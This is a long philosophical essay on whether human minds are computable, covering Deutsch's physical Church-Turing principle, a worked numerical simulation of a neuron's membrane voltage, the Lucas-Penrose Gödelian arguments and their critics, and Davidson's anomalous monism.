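In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) wanted a principle with the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics. He proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A machine operates by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, that motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be written in finitely many symbols. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the original system. If the system involves chance, the machine must give each result with the same probability as the system does. Deutsch's standard is therefore close to the output reading, but it does not allow approximation.

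No Turing machine can meet this standard if classical physics is true, because a classical voltage can take any value in a continuous range, and there are more such values than finite inputs for a Turing machine. Deutsch could have settled for approximation, as Copeland and Shagrir do. Instead, he replaced the Turing machine with a different machine, since classical physics is false.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit can be in a combination of the two, described by a pair of numbers called amplitudes, which determine how likely a measurement is to find each value. Amplitudes vary continuously, so a quantum computer has a continuum of possible starting states, and the counting problem does not arise. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any system whose state can be described by finitely many amplitudes, if its surroundings disturb it at least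 slightly. He read the third law of thermodynamics as implying that they always do. The disturbance helps because a computer that chooses at random among several programs can match a noisy process exactly, but could only approximate a perfectly isolated one.

Deutsch gave a proof of this result, but it is a conjecture that every finite system in nature is of the right kind. He thought the question had to remain open until physicists understood the universe better, although what they knew about black holes seemed to him to favour the principle.

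Deutsch's need for a quantum computer is compatible with premise 3, which concerns Turing machines, because the premise allows approximation. A Turing machine can store a quantum computer's amplitudes as decimals and update them by arithmetic at each step. Three quantum bits have eight amplitudes, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, and every additional bit doubles the number. Three hundred bits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. Deutsch's machine therefore computes no function on the whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, likewise treat the two as equal in what they can compute, though researchers suspect that quantum computers are much faster at some tasks.

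Deutsch wrote that no classical system can approximate certain correlations between quantum measurements, but that restriction applies to separated devices that cannot communicate. A single Turing machine can calculate the probabilities for both measurements together.

### From the principles to actual physics

Physicists often take premise 3 as a working assumption. For example, Wolpert (2024) uses it in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to connect physics with computer science when he asks whether the universe could be a computer simulation. But Borsten and Kim point out that each physical theory has its own physical thesis, and the thesis may be true for one theory and false for another.

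Nobody has proved that quantum computers can simulate all of known physics. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* reports that John Preskill and his collaborators showed that quantum computers can efficiently simulate some simpler relatives of the Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles. At that time they had not done this for the full Standard Model, and the situation for general relativity was less clear.

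One obstacle to simulating physics on a computer is that the obvious way of putting certain particle theories on a grid introduces a symmetry that the real particles lack. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns against calling physics uncomputable just because the first method someone tried has failed. His *On whether we’re living in a simulation* leaves open whether a computer could simulate the final theory of physics, whatever that turns out to be.

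A brain should be an easier case than the universe, because it contains no black holes. It consists of atomic nuclei and electrons that attract and repel each other electrically. In a comment on the blog post *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* by Elwes, the mathematical physicist John Baez says he proved in his undergraduate thesis that Schrödinger's equation, which governs how quantum states change over time, is computable for charged particles. This means that a Turing machine can calculate, to any accuracy, how the state evolves over a given length of time. The equation leaves out relativity and the emission of light, so the result isn't quite a proof for real brains, but it makes premise 3 considerably more plausible for brains than for physics in general.

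### A worked example: the voltage across a membrane

A single neuron shows what simulation "to any desired accuracy" involves. When a small steady current flows into a resting neuron, the voltage across its membrane rises quickly at first and then levels off. If the neuron does not fire, a standard model of this is

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here V is the voltage above its resting level, dV/dt is its rate of change, R is the membrane's resistance, I is the current, and τ determines how quickly the membrane responds. If τ is 20 milliseconds (ms), RI is 10 millivolts (mV), and V starts at zero, the exact solution is V = 10(1 − e^(−t/20)), where t is time in milliseconds. After 20 ms the voltage is 6.321 mV.

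A computer can get close to this without the exact solution by using Euler's method. It calculates how fast the voltage is changing, updates the voltage as if that rate stayed constant for a short step, and repeats. With steps of 0.1 ms, it takes two hundred steps to reach 20 ms. The first step adds 0.1/20 × (10 − 0) = 0.05 mV, and the second adds slightly less, 0.1/20 × (10 − 0.05) = 0.04975 mV.

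| Length of step | Number of steps | Voltage after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20 | 6.415 mV | 0.094 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 6.330 mV | 0.009 mV |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000 | 6.322 mV | 0.001 mV |

The results are all slightly too high, because the real voltage rises more and more slowly during each step. Making the steps ten times shorter makes the error about ten times smaller. With steps of *h* ms, for any *h* up to 20, the error after 20 ms is provably at most *h*/4 mV. Anyone who wants the answer to within 0.001 mV can therefore choose steps of 0.004 ms before starting. Every step is arithmetic with fractions, so Turing's clerk could do the whole calculation on paper.

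The example shows that a Turing machine can handle a continuous quantity if an approximate answer will do, but it shows much less about a whole brain. This equation is unusual in that each step shrinks the errors left over from earlier ones. In a chaotic system those errors grow, so the computer needs more digits and shorter steps the further ahead it predicts. A real neuron also has channels that open and close as the voltage changes, which is how it fires, and a brain has billions of neurons that influence one another.

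The table omits errors that arise because the equation simplifies the neuron. A computer could solve the equation to a hundred decimal places and still be wrong about the neuron by a millivolt. Premise 3 is about the physical process, so establishing it for the brain would require a guarantee like *h*/4 for the laws that brains actually follow. Baez's result is a step in that direction.

We can use the same numbers to see why line 5 of the argument mentions probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the neuron fires if its voltage reaches 6.325 mV within 20 ms. The real voltage stays just below this, but the simulation with steps of 0.1 ms goes above it and wrongly predicts that the neuron fires. In a brain simulation, a mistake like that might turn "Sydney" into "Canberra". Steps of 0.01 ms are small enough to give the right prediction here. But if the real voltage after 20 ms were exactly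 equal to the threshold, better and better approximations might never settle whether the neuron fires, as with Copeland's device for comparing two charges. With a little noise in the neuron, the *probability* of firing would change smoothly with the voltage, so a small error in the voltage would cause only a small error in the probability.

### Elwes's three ways out

Elwes, a mathematician, wrote his post after reading an article by Alex Knapp called "Why your brain isn't a computer". He thinks that anyone who denies that the human mind is computable has to take one of three positions:

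- The mind requires an extra metaphysical ingredient.
- The mind is a hypercomputer.
- The mind relies in an essential way on a non-computable process, which Elwes takes to mean an element of randomness.

He considers it most likely that the mind is computable. After that he ranks randomness, then the metaphysical ingredient, and finally the hypercomputer.

This challenge to sceptics is useful, but two of the three positions are compatible with the output reading. A soul might respond to events according to rules that a Turing machine could also follow, so a believer in souls would have to add that the soul's behaviour is uncomputable. The output reading requires only probabilities, so a sceptic who relies on chance also has to claim that these probabilities are uncomputable.

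The list also omits uncomputable processes that are neither random nor hypercomputation. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir imagine two ordinary Turing machines that share a tape. One prints only 1s and the other only 0s. The laws of their universe fix the timing of each machine's steps, so nothing happens by chance. But no Turing machine can compute that timing, and the resulting sequence on the tape encodes which programs halt. The pair would hardly count as a hypercomputer if nobody can query it. A brain could in theory contain such a process without using it to calculate anything. Elwes could easily repair the list by widening his second position to cover every non-random physical process that no Turing machine can simulate.

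Some sceptics would reject the choice altogether. Knapp objects that the brain isn't structured like a Turing machine. Elwes replies that his phone doesn't look much like one either, and that very different systems have turned out to compute the same functions. This is a good answer to the claim that an unusual structure must give the brain unusual powers. It doesn't address the view that the brain, like a storm, doesn't work by computing. People who hold that view reject the explanatory reading, and they can do so without taking any of the three positions.

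Baez also points out that nobody knows which quantum states of a brain correspond to a definite state of mind, and he thinks the idea could turn out to be ambiguous. If so, there might be no single correct answer about what a simulation of someone's mind has to reproduce. The output reading largely avoids this problem, since it is usually clear what a person said.

### Must artificial general intelligence be possible?

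In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argued from his principle that artificial general intelligence, a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, must be possible. He reasoned that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as one likes, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Deutsch believed at the time that the field had made no progress in six decades, so he was not extrapolating from the success of any program.

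Deutsch used the same point against Searle, who thought that comparing the mind to a computer program was no better than earlier comparisons to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch replied that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor. He was more confident here than in his 1985 paper, where he left open whether nature obeys the principle. His reply also only partly answers Searle, since a computer could emulate a steam engine as well.

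Deutsch's conclusion about artificial general intelligence survives this objection because he defines such intelligence by what it can do. A program that gave a person's responses to every question and problem, with the right probabilities, would pass any test of ability that the person would pass. The conclusion is therefore about as secure as premise 3 is for brains. Deutsch also writes that such a program would be a person while running, and that depriving it of its computer would be murder or at least false imprisonment. For him this follows too, because he thinks people matter for their ability to create new explanations. Anyone who thinks that a person must also have experiences will want a separate argument for the sufficiency reading.

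Knowing that a suitable program exists doesn't help much in finding it. An emulation that tracked every ion in a brain could be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Deutsch thought that programmers first needed a better philosophical account of how people create explanations. Elwes thinks that the mind is probably computable, but he compares people who talk of reverse-engineering the brain to a toddler planning a trip to Mars.

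## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed machines

If people can do something that no Turing machine can, the argument from physics has a false premise. Either the physical Church-Turing thesis is false of brains, or minds are not physical. The usual candidate for such an ability is mathematical insight. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine could match it, and the mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to Putnam's (1995) review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Lucas concluded that the mind has little to do with the physics and chemistry of the brain. Penrose concluded that uncomputable processes occur in the brain and that describing them will require new physics.

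Both men were attacking the output reading, at least for mathematical questions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, narrows the issue to whether a Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical results that an idealised human mind could, given unlimited time and memory. The idealisation matters because a real mathematician proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and some machine could print those from a list.

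### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check any proof in it. A computer could also list all the system's theorems by going through every string of symbols in order of length and picking out the correct proofs. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

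Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption. If every statement of arithmetic is either true or false, each such system therefore fails to prove some arithmetical truth.

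The second theorem gives an example of a truth that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, namely the arithmetical statement of its own consistency. Gödel assigned code numbers to proofs, much as Turing later did to machines, so the claim that PA is consistent becomes a claim about numbers: no number is the code of a proof in PA that 0 = 1.

A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It can't prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on. A mathematician who accepts all these systems can go beyond each of them in turn, which may suggest that she can go beyond any system.

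### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued for the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no proof the mind can conceive will solve, or both. He had in mind problems about whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers.

Koellner reconstructs the argument using an idealised mathematician who proves only truths. Suppose that some Turing machine prints exactly the arithmetical statements she can prove. Those statements are then the theorems of a formal system, and the system is consistent because they are all true. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the system leaves some arithmetical statement undecided. Either that statement or its negation is true, but she can prove neither, since she can prove only what the machine prints. So if she is equivalent to a machine,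 there is an arithmetical truth she can never prove.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and thought that both halves counted against materialism. He reasoned that if the mind surpasses every machine, its working can't be reduced to that of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also reasoned that if there are unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be a human creation, because a creator would know everything about his creation. Neither inference is very convincing. A brain with finitely many parts could still follow uncomputable laws, and someone who invents a board game need not know whether the first player can always win.

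Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, but he admitted that he could prove neither. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), logicians agree that he definitively showed that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, but nobody has found compelling evidence for or against either half of this disjunction.

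### Lucas's challenge

Lucas claimed to have established the first half. He imagined a contest with a mechanist, someone who thinks the mind is a machine. The mechanist presents a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas asks whether it is consistent. In a 1996 restatement that Anand quotes in *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas said that if the mechanist can't vouch for the machine's consistency, it "fails at the first examination". If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas points to the machine's Gödel statement, which the machine can't prove if it is consistent. Lucas can see that this statement is true, so the machine is not a model of his mind.

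But Gödel's proof shows Lucas only that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. As Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the machine can prove this conditional too. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent. The mechanist's failure to guarantee this does not help Lucas's argument, because a machine could match him perfectly even if no one could certify that it was consistent.

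Koellner shows how hard it can be to tell whether a machine is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars for settling it. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation will never find a counterexample. Take a machine that prints everything that follows from PA together with the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the calculation eventually finds a counterexample, which PA can verify, so the machine prints a contradiction. If the hypothesis is true, all the machine's axioms are true, so the machine is consistent. Lucas therefore can't tell whether this machine is consistent without settling the Riemann hypothesis.

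Lucas could reply that an idealised mathematician could determine whether a machine's formal system is consistent. However, the argument requires her to do this for every machine that a mechanist might produce. Anyone who could do that would be acting as an oracle, and Lucas can't assume that people have this ability when it is what he is trying to prove.

Putnam argues that Lucas confuses two statements. The first is that the methods mathematicians use are consistent, which Lucas might reasonably believe. The second is an enormously complicated statement of arithmetic about one particular program. Even if the program does capture those methods, Lucas can't use the first statement to recognise that the second is true unless he also knows what the program does.

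### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose bases his argument on the halting problem instead of a statement about consistency. He lists all computations that act on a single number as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. He then supposes that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given two numbers, *q* and *n*, A is meant to halt only when it has established that C*q* never halts on input *n*.

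1. Assume that A is sound, meaning that if A halts on *q* and *n*, then C*q* really does run for ever on *n*.
2. Give A the same number twice. This is a computation that acts on a single number, so it is on the list at some place *k*. Running C*k* on *n* is the same as running A on *n* and *n*.
3. Now let *n* be *k*. Running C*k* on *k* is the same as running A on *k* and *k*.
4. If this computation halted, A would have halted on *k* and *k*, so by step 1 C*k* would run for ever on *k*. But that is the same computation, so it would both halt and run for ever. It therefore never halts.
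5. We now know that C*k* never halts on *k*. A will never establish this, because A never halts on *k* and *k*.
6. So we know something that A can't establish, and A does not contain all our methods after all.

The proof closely resembles the one showing that machine H is impossible. H could not exist because it had to answer in every case. A is allowed to run forever without answering, so there are many sound procedures of this kind, and for each of them the proof finds a case that it never answers.

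The reasoning works for a simple procedure. Suppose A runs C*q* on *n* and records the machine's internal state, tape and head position after every step. If the same combination of all three ever occurs twice, A halts. If C*q* halts first, A goes into an endless loop. This A is sound, because a Turing machine that returns to the same combination will repeat the same steps forever. Anyone who understands this can follow steps 2 to 5 and learn that C*k* never halts on *k*. Adding this fact to A gives a better procedure, but that procedure will fail in the same way on a different number.

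The whole argument therefore depends on step 1. We know that the loop detector is sound because we can understand it completely, but nobody has shown that we could understand a procedure that matched all of human mathematics. Penrose recognised this and concluded at this stage that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm. Chalmers accepts that conclusion, as does Putnam on certain assumptions about what knowledge requires. Both point out that mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm that they can't know to be sound.

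### Could we fail to recognise our own program?

Penrose tried to exclude this possibility. He treated the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules of inference. If mathematicians use it, he argued, they must find the axioms obviously true and would hardly rely on a rule they regarded as "fundamentally dubious". So they could check the axioms and rules one at a time and find that the whole system is sound.

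Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. For any such program there is a set of axioms and rules that yields the same theorems, but one of the rules might be about as complicated as the program itself. A person could use such a rule reliably without being able to analyse it. Most English speakers can tell that "the big red bus" sounds right and "the red big bus" doesn't, though few could write down the rule they are following, let alone prove anything about it.

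Penrose discussed programs simple enough to "appreciate in a perfectly conscious way", and programs so complicated that nobody could write them down. He dismissed the second kind partly because artificial intelligence could not then succeed in practice, but that is irrelevant to whether a computer could simulate the brain in principle. Putnam imagines a case between the two, in which the program fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. People could write the program down, and even read it, without being able to tell whether everything it prints is true.

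So a person might be a machine without knowing which one. Gödel allowed for this in 1951, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised it against Lucas in 1967. Neuroscientists might be able to find out which machine a person is by examining their brain and working out the program. Suppose they told Penrose his program and he trusted them. He could then deduce that the program is sound and that its Gödel statement is true. Chalmers sees no contradiction in this, because Penrose would be relying on something he had learned from outside, and the program was only supposed to capture what he could work out by himself.

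### What an ideal mathematician could know about herself

Logicians have made some of these claims precise enough to prove. Koellner uses a formal theory called EAT, which combines the axioms of PA with axioms about truth and about what an idealised mathematician can prove, or "know". The axioms about knowledge are generous:

- She knows every truth of elementary logic.
- If she knows that *p* implies *q*, and she knows *p*, then she knows *q*.
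- Whatever she knows is true.
- If she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

She also knows all the axioms of EAT. This is far beyond any real person, since some truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants it anyway to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage. If they can't prove their conclusion about such a powerful mind, they won't be able to prove it about a weaker one either.

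The logician William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction follows from EAT. He also distinguished three claims a mechanist might make about the mathematician. In each, "she is a machine" means that the arithmetical statements she can know are exactly those that some Turing machine prints.

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| She is a machine. | Yes | Reinhardt |
| She knows that she is a machine. | Yes | Carlson |
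| There is a particular machine that she knows she is. | No | Reinhardt |

The last claim fails. Suppose she knows that she is machine 17 and that whatever she knows is true. She can then deduce that machine 17 prints only truths and is therefore consistent. Its consistency is a statement of arithmetic that she now knows, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem machine 17 can't print it, so she isn't machine 17.

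Reinhardt conjectured that she could nevertheless know that she is *some* machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 with a much more difficult construction. It is easy to confuse knowing that one is some machine with knowing which machine one is. A guest at a party of four hundred people knows that at least two guests share a birthday, but probably can't say which two. Koellner suspects that a similar confusion led some people to think they had proved that the mind is not a machine, when they had only seen why it could not know which machine it is.

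Since the first two claims are consistent with EAT, no argument that uses only EAT's axioms can refute them. Koellner says only that EAT "would seem to" cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, because they never listed all their assumptions. This consistency is not evidence that anyone *is* a machine, because EAT's axioms would also hold of a mathematician who knew every truth of arithmetic, and no machine could match her. Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no mathematical argument for the uncomputability of cognition has won general acceptance, and infers that there is no known logical reason why artificial intelligence should fail.

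### Penrose's second argument

Near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, partly in the form of a dialogue with a robot, Penrose gave another argument, which Chalmers considers much better than the first. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and find it sound. In Chalmers's simplified version, Penrose would reason like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures my powers of reasoning.
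2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, I get a larger system F′, which is also sound.
3. So the Gödel statement of F′ is true, and I can see that it is.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that statement.
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F with the added information that I am F.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

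Chalmers notes that this shows only that Penrose can't *know* that he is F. That would still be striking, because it would mean that no neuroscientist could ever inform him that he is F. The second argument blocks the earlier reply about outside information by adding that information to the system.

Chalmers finds the problem in step 2, where Penrose is certain of his own soundness. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that Penrose is a machine. A reasoner who can do arithmetic, can tell what she believes, and knows that she draws simple logical consequences can use Gödel's methods to construct a statement G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". She reasons that if she believed G, she would notice that she believed it and conclude that G is false, so she would believe a contradiction. She is certain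 that she never believes contradictions, so she concludes that she does not believe G. Since G is equivalent to that conclusion, she concludes that G is true. But now she believes G, so by the same reasoning she believes a contradiction.

This reasoning is the same whether she is a machine, a human being or an angel. The obvious assumption to give up is that she is certain of her own soundness, since the others are so modest. So when Penrose reaches a contradiction and rejects the supposition that he is F, he is probably rejecting the wrong premise. He may well be sound, but he can't have the unqualified certainty of it that the argument requires.

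The mathematician in EAT knows that whatever she knows is true, but she avoids the same trap because EAT's language limits how she can refer to her own knowledge. In EAT, "she knows that" attaches directly to a statement, as "not" does. It isn't a property of code numbers, so she can't construct a statement that refers to itself as G does. Koellner cites results by Gödel, Richard Montague and others showing that, under fairly general conditions, such theories are inconsistent if they treat knowledge as a property of code numbers.

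To formalise Penrose's second argument, logicians therefore need a theory that permits self-reference without producing paradoxes. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) uses a system called DTK, in which truth and provability can apply to statements about truth and provability. Gödel's disjunction is also provable in DTK. Some self-referential statements are *indeterminate* in this system, so inferring from such a statement that it is true, or that the ideal mathematician can prove it, requires care. Koellner finds that Penrose's argument makes both inferences with indeterminate statements. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) defends the two inferences by reading them as restricted to statements of arithmetic, but concedes that the argument remains partly inconclusive.

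Stern is more pessimistic in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. He shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but the strategy then relies on a feature of the theory that he calls pathological. Gödel had hoped that solving paradoxes of this kind would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. So far, the proposed solutions have mostly helped to explain why Penrose's proof fails.

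### Mathematicians who change their minds

Real mathematicians, unlike the ideal one, make mistakes. Putnam remarked that a real mathematician's output contains contradictions, especially if we imagine it continuing forever, so the question of proving it consistent may not arise. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their errors when they think again. Putnam replied that a program simulating them would then also have to be able to retract earlier conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs.

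Chalmers prefers not to rest the case against Penrose on human error. If error were the only flaw in the argument, a machine could do all the arithmetic that people can do only by being unsound, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

Yasha Savelyev's work takes up Putnam's point about changing one's mind. In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) initially claimed to show that some of the brain's thought processes are not computable. He did not use Gödel's theorem, but he assumed what he called a weak soundness hypothesis about human reasoning, so a sceptic could object to his argument at much the same point as to Penrose's.

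In *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Savelyev (2022) argues that Penrose's kind of argument must contain an error. Penrose's argument provides a recipe for turning the description of any machine into a statement which that machine can't prove. A machine could carry out every step of the recipe, so it is hard to see how the recipe could show that people surpass all machines. Savelyev admits that this doesn't identify the error. The error is most likely in the judgement that the machine is sound, which the recipe doesn't supply.

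The later paper deals with machines that can retract what they have printed. A statement belongs to such a machine's *stable* output if the machine prints it at some point and never retracts it afterwards. For example, an ordinary computer could work through a list of equations, printing that each has no solution in whole numbers. It could then try one set of numbers after another and retract a statement whenever it found a solution. Its stable output would consist of exactly the equations that have no solution. No Turing machine could list exactly those equations without ever retracting one. The computer's list is correct only in the long run, and nobody watching could tell in general which of its statements were final.

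This creates a problem for Gödel's disjunction. Suppose the idealised mathematician "can prove" whatever statements she would eventually settle on after correcting all her mistakes. Perhaps no machine can list those statements, which would make the first half of the disjunction true of her. Yet she could still be an ordinary computer, like the one with the equations, and a Turing machine could calculate her response at every moment of her life. So if we idealise her this way, even a proof that no machine can list her theorems would not count against the output reading.

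Savelyev therefore proved versions of both incompleteness theorems for stable output. They require 1-consistency, a slightly stronger condition than consistency. A 1-consistent system never proves that a number with a given checkable property exists while also proving, of each particular number, that it lacks the property. If a machine's stable output includes PA and is 1-consistent, the output doesn't prove every true statement of arithmetic, and it doesn't prove its own 1-consistency. So Putnam was right that Gödel's original theorem doesn't cover programs that revise their output, but such programs have limits of the same kind.

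Savelyev applies the result to humanity as a whole, taking its output to be whatever arithmetic most people would accept, revised as often as necessary over an infinite future. If this output includes PA, at least one of the following is true: it is not the stable output of any Turing machine, it is not 1-consistent, or there is a truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. In the first case, Savelyev infers that some of the brain processes behind the output are uncomputable.

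He dismisses the second possibility because human knowledge seems to converge on the truth. That is a lot to infer from a few thousand years of mathematics, but even if he is right, the third possibility looks much less disturbing than Gödel would have thought. The unprovable statement that Savelyev constructs contains the complete program of a machine that reproduces all of humanity's mathematics, including every future correction. It would be more surprising if people could determine whether such a statement is true than if they could not.

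## The argument that minds and organisms cannot be reduced to a computable model

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and machines can't. Other critics claim that minds and living bodies are organised in a way that can't be described as a computer would need. Some think that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Others accept that everything about a person is physical but doubt that anyone could ever write down the equations. Judging these objections requires separating two things that a reductionist might be asked to supply.

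### The rule F and the function g

Let *s* be the complete physical state of a woman and her surroundings at one moment, and let F be the rule that turns each state into the state a millisecond later. (If chance plays a part, F gives the probability of each possible next state.) After two milliseconds the state is F(F(*s*)). Let g map each physical state to the mental description that is true of her in that state, such as "she thinks the capital is Sydney". The sequence g(*s*), g(F(*s*)), g(F(F(*s*))) and so on then describes her mental life.

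A Turing machine that can compute both F and g can compute this whole series by applying F as often as necessary and then g. A machine that can compute F but not g could compute the state of her brain from one millisecond to the next, but could not in general compute what she was thinking.

Supervenience ensures that the function g exists but, as the halting problem showed, not that g is computable. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, three live cells in a row become a column of three at the next step, then a row again, and so on for ever. F is easy to compute here, since it only involves counting each cell's live neighbours. A pattern can be described by its number of live cells, which a computer can find by counting, or by whether it will eventually die out. The second description also depends only on the present pattern, and for the row of three the answer is no. But players can build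 patterns that imitate any Turing machine, and no program can correctly determine for every pattern whether it will die out.

The second description is uncomputable because it concerns an unlimited future, like the questions that only Copeland and Shagrir's super-bold thesis covers. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, notes that some questions about the mathematics of complex dynamical systems are undecidable too. Most mental descriptions don't concern an unlimited future. For example, whether the woman is thirsty now doesn't depend on what she will do later.

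Many mental descriptions do depend on things outside her head, which is why *s* includes her surroundings. In PhilPapers' 2020 survey of professional philosophers (*Survey Results*), 58% accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, the view that what people think depends partly on their surroundings. Externalism isn't a reason to think g is uncomputable, though a simulation may have to start early enough to cover the relevant parts of her past.

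A more technical difficulty also arose for a neuron exactly at its firing threshold. "She has made up her mind" is either true or false, but physical quantities seem to vary continuously, so approximations may never settle a borderline case. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a kettle has reached 100 degrees, so it tells us little about minds in particular, and we can again avoid it if g outputs a degree or a probability.

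### What each reading needs

The simulation reading requires only F, because supervenience connects the simulation with the woman's mind even if nobody can translate the dynamics of her brain into thoughts.

The output reading needs a little more than F, because a list of particle positions isn't yet an answer to a question. A computer also has to work out the word "Canberra" from the movements of her vocal muscles. This is much easier than computing g, and speech-recognition software already does something similar with recorded sound.

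Explanatory reductionism requires both g and a way to derive g from physics. A proof that nobody could derive g would therefore refute explanatory reductionism without affecting the simulation reading.

The best-known argument against explanatory reductionism works this way. In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor pointed out that creatures with very different nervous systems might share a mental state, an idea called multiple realisability. For example, a person and an octopus can perhaps both be in pain, though their brains have little in common. Fodor argued that the physical states that count as pain might share no physical feature, in which case no law of physics would correspond to a law about pain.

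Multiple realisability means that g maps many physical states to the same mental description. Chandaria and colleagues regard this as an ordinary consequence of describing anything at a lower resolution. Different arrangements of gas molecules can have the same temperature and pressure, and a laptop and a person with index cards can sort a list by the same method. Physicists calculate the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, so a function can be many-to-one and still be computable. The simulation reading also doesn't require a general formula for pain, because a computer could simulate the octopus with a rule F for octopuses and the person with a rule for people.

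Multiple realisability matters more for the sufficiency reading. Chandaria and colleagues caution that even if two materials can realise the same mental state, it doesn't follow that every material can. An octopus in pain would be evidence that pain doesn't require a human brain, but not evidence that pain could occur in silicon.

### Davidson's missing laws

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), went further than Fodor and denied that there are any strict laws connecting the mental with the physical. He nevertheless used this denial to argue that mental events *are* physical events:

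1. At least some mental events have physical causes or effects. If a man perceives that a ship is approaching, an approaching ship must have caused him to believe it.
2. Events related as cause and effect fall under strict deterministic laws.
3. There are no strict deterministic laws for predicting and explaining mental events.

The second premise implies that some strict law covers the ship and the belief. Since the third premise rules out a strict law that describes the belief as a belief, the law must describe it in other terms, and Davidson thought that only physics could supply them. So the man's coming to believe that a ship is approaching has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* calls this token identity, meaning that each particular mental event is some particular physical event. Types of mental event,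 such as believing that a ship is approaching, do not reduce to types of physical event.

Davidson based the third premise on how people work out what others believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought there was no mental reality to study apart from the "normative and holistic perspectives of interpretation". Suppose the woman says "Sydney". Whether she believes that Sydney is the capital or has made a slip depends on what else she says and believes, so interpretation is holistic. It is also normative, because interpreters try to find her reasonable. If she has just described her job at the parliament in Canberra, they will call her answer a slip. Physics has no counterpart to the requirement that a person make sense, so Davidson saw no prospect of fixed rules for getting from brain states to beliefs.

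Davidson also held that the mental supervenes on the physical. *Anomalism and Supervenience* (2020), a survey of the debate, examines the view that this dependence exists but is not lawlike. If g exists, everyone in total physical state *s* has the thoughts g(*s*), without exception, and this at least resembles the kind of strict law that Davidson denied. A defender of Davidson can reply that a statement about one extremely detailed state, which will probably never recur, is not a law that anyone could use to predict or explain a belief. That reply seems fair, but then the absence of laws in Davidson's sense doesn't show that g is uncomputable. It may only show that g has no short or systematic description.

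Davidson's view doesn't undermine F. His second premise is that strict laws cover every cause and effect, which is more than many defenders of the simulation reading need. They still have to show that the laws are computable, which determinism doesn't guarantee. The explanatory reading is more vulnerable to his view, although psychologists who offer computational explanations usually claim only that people tend to behave in a certain way when nothing interferes. Davidson didn't object to such generalisations.

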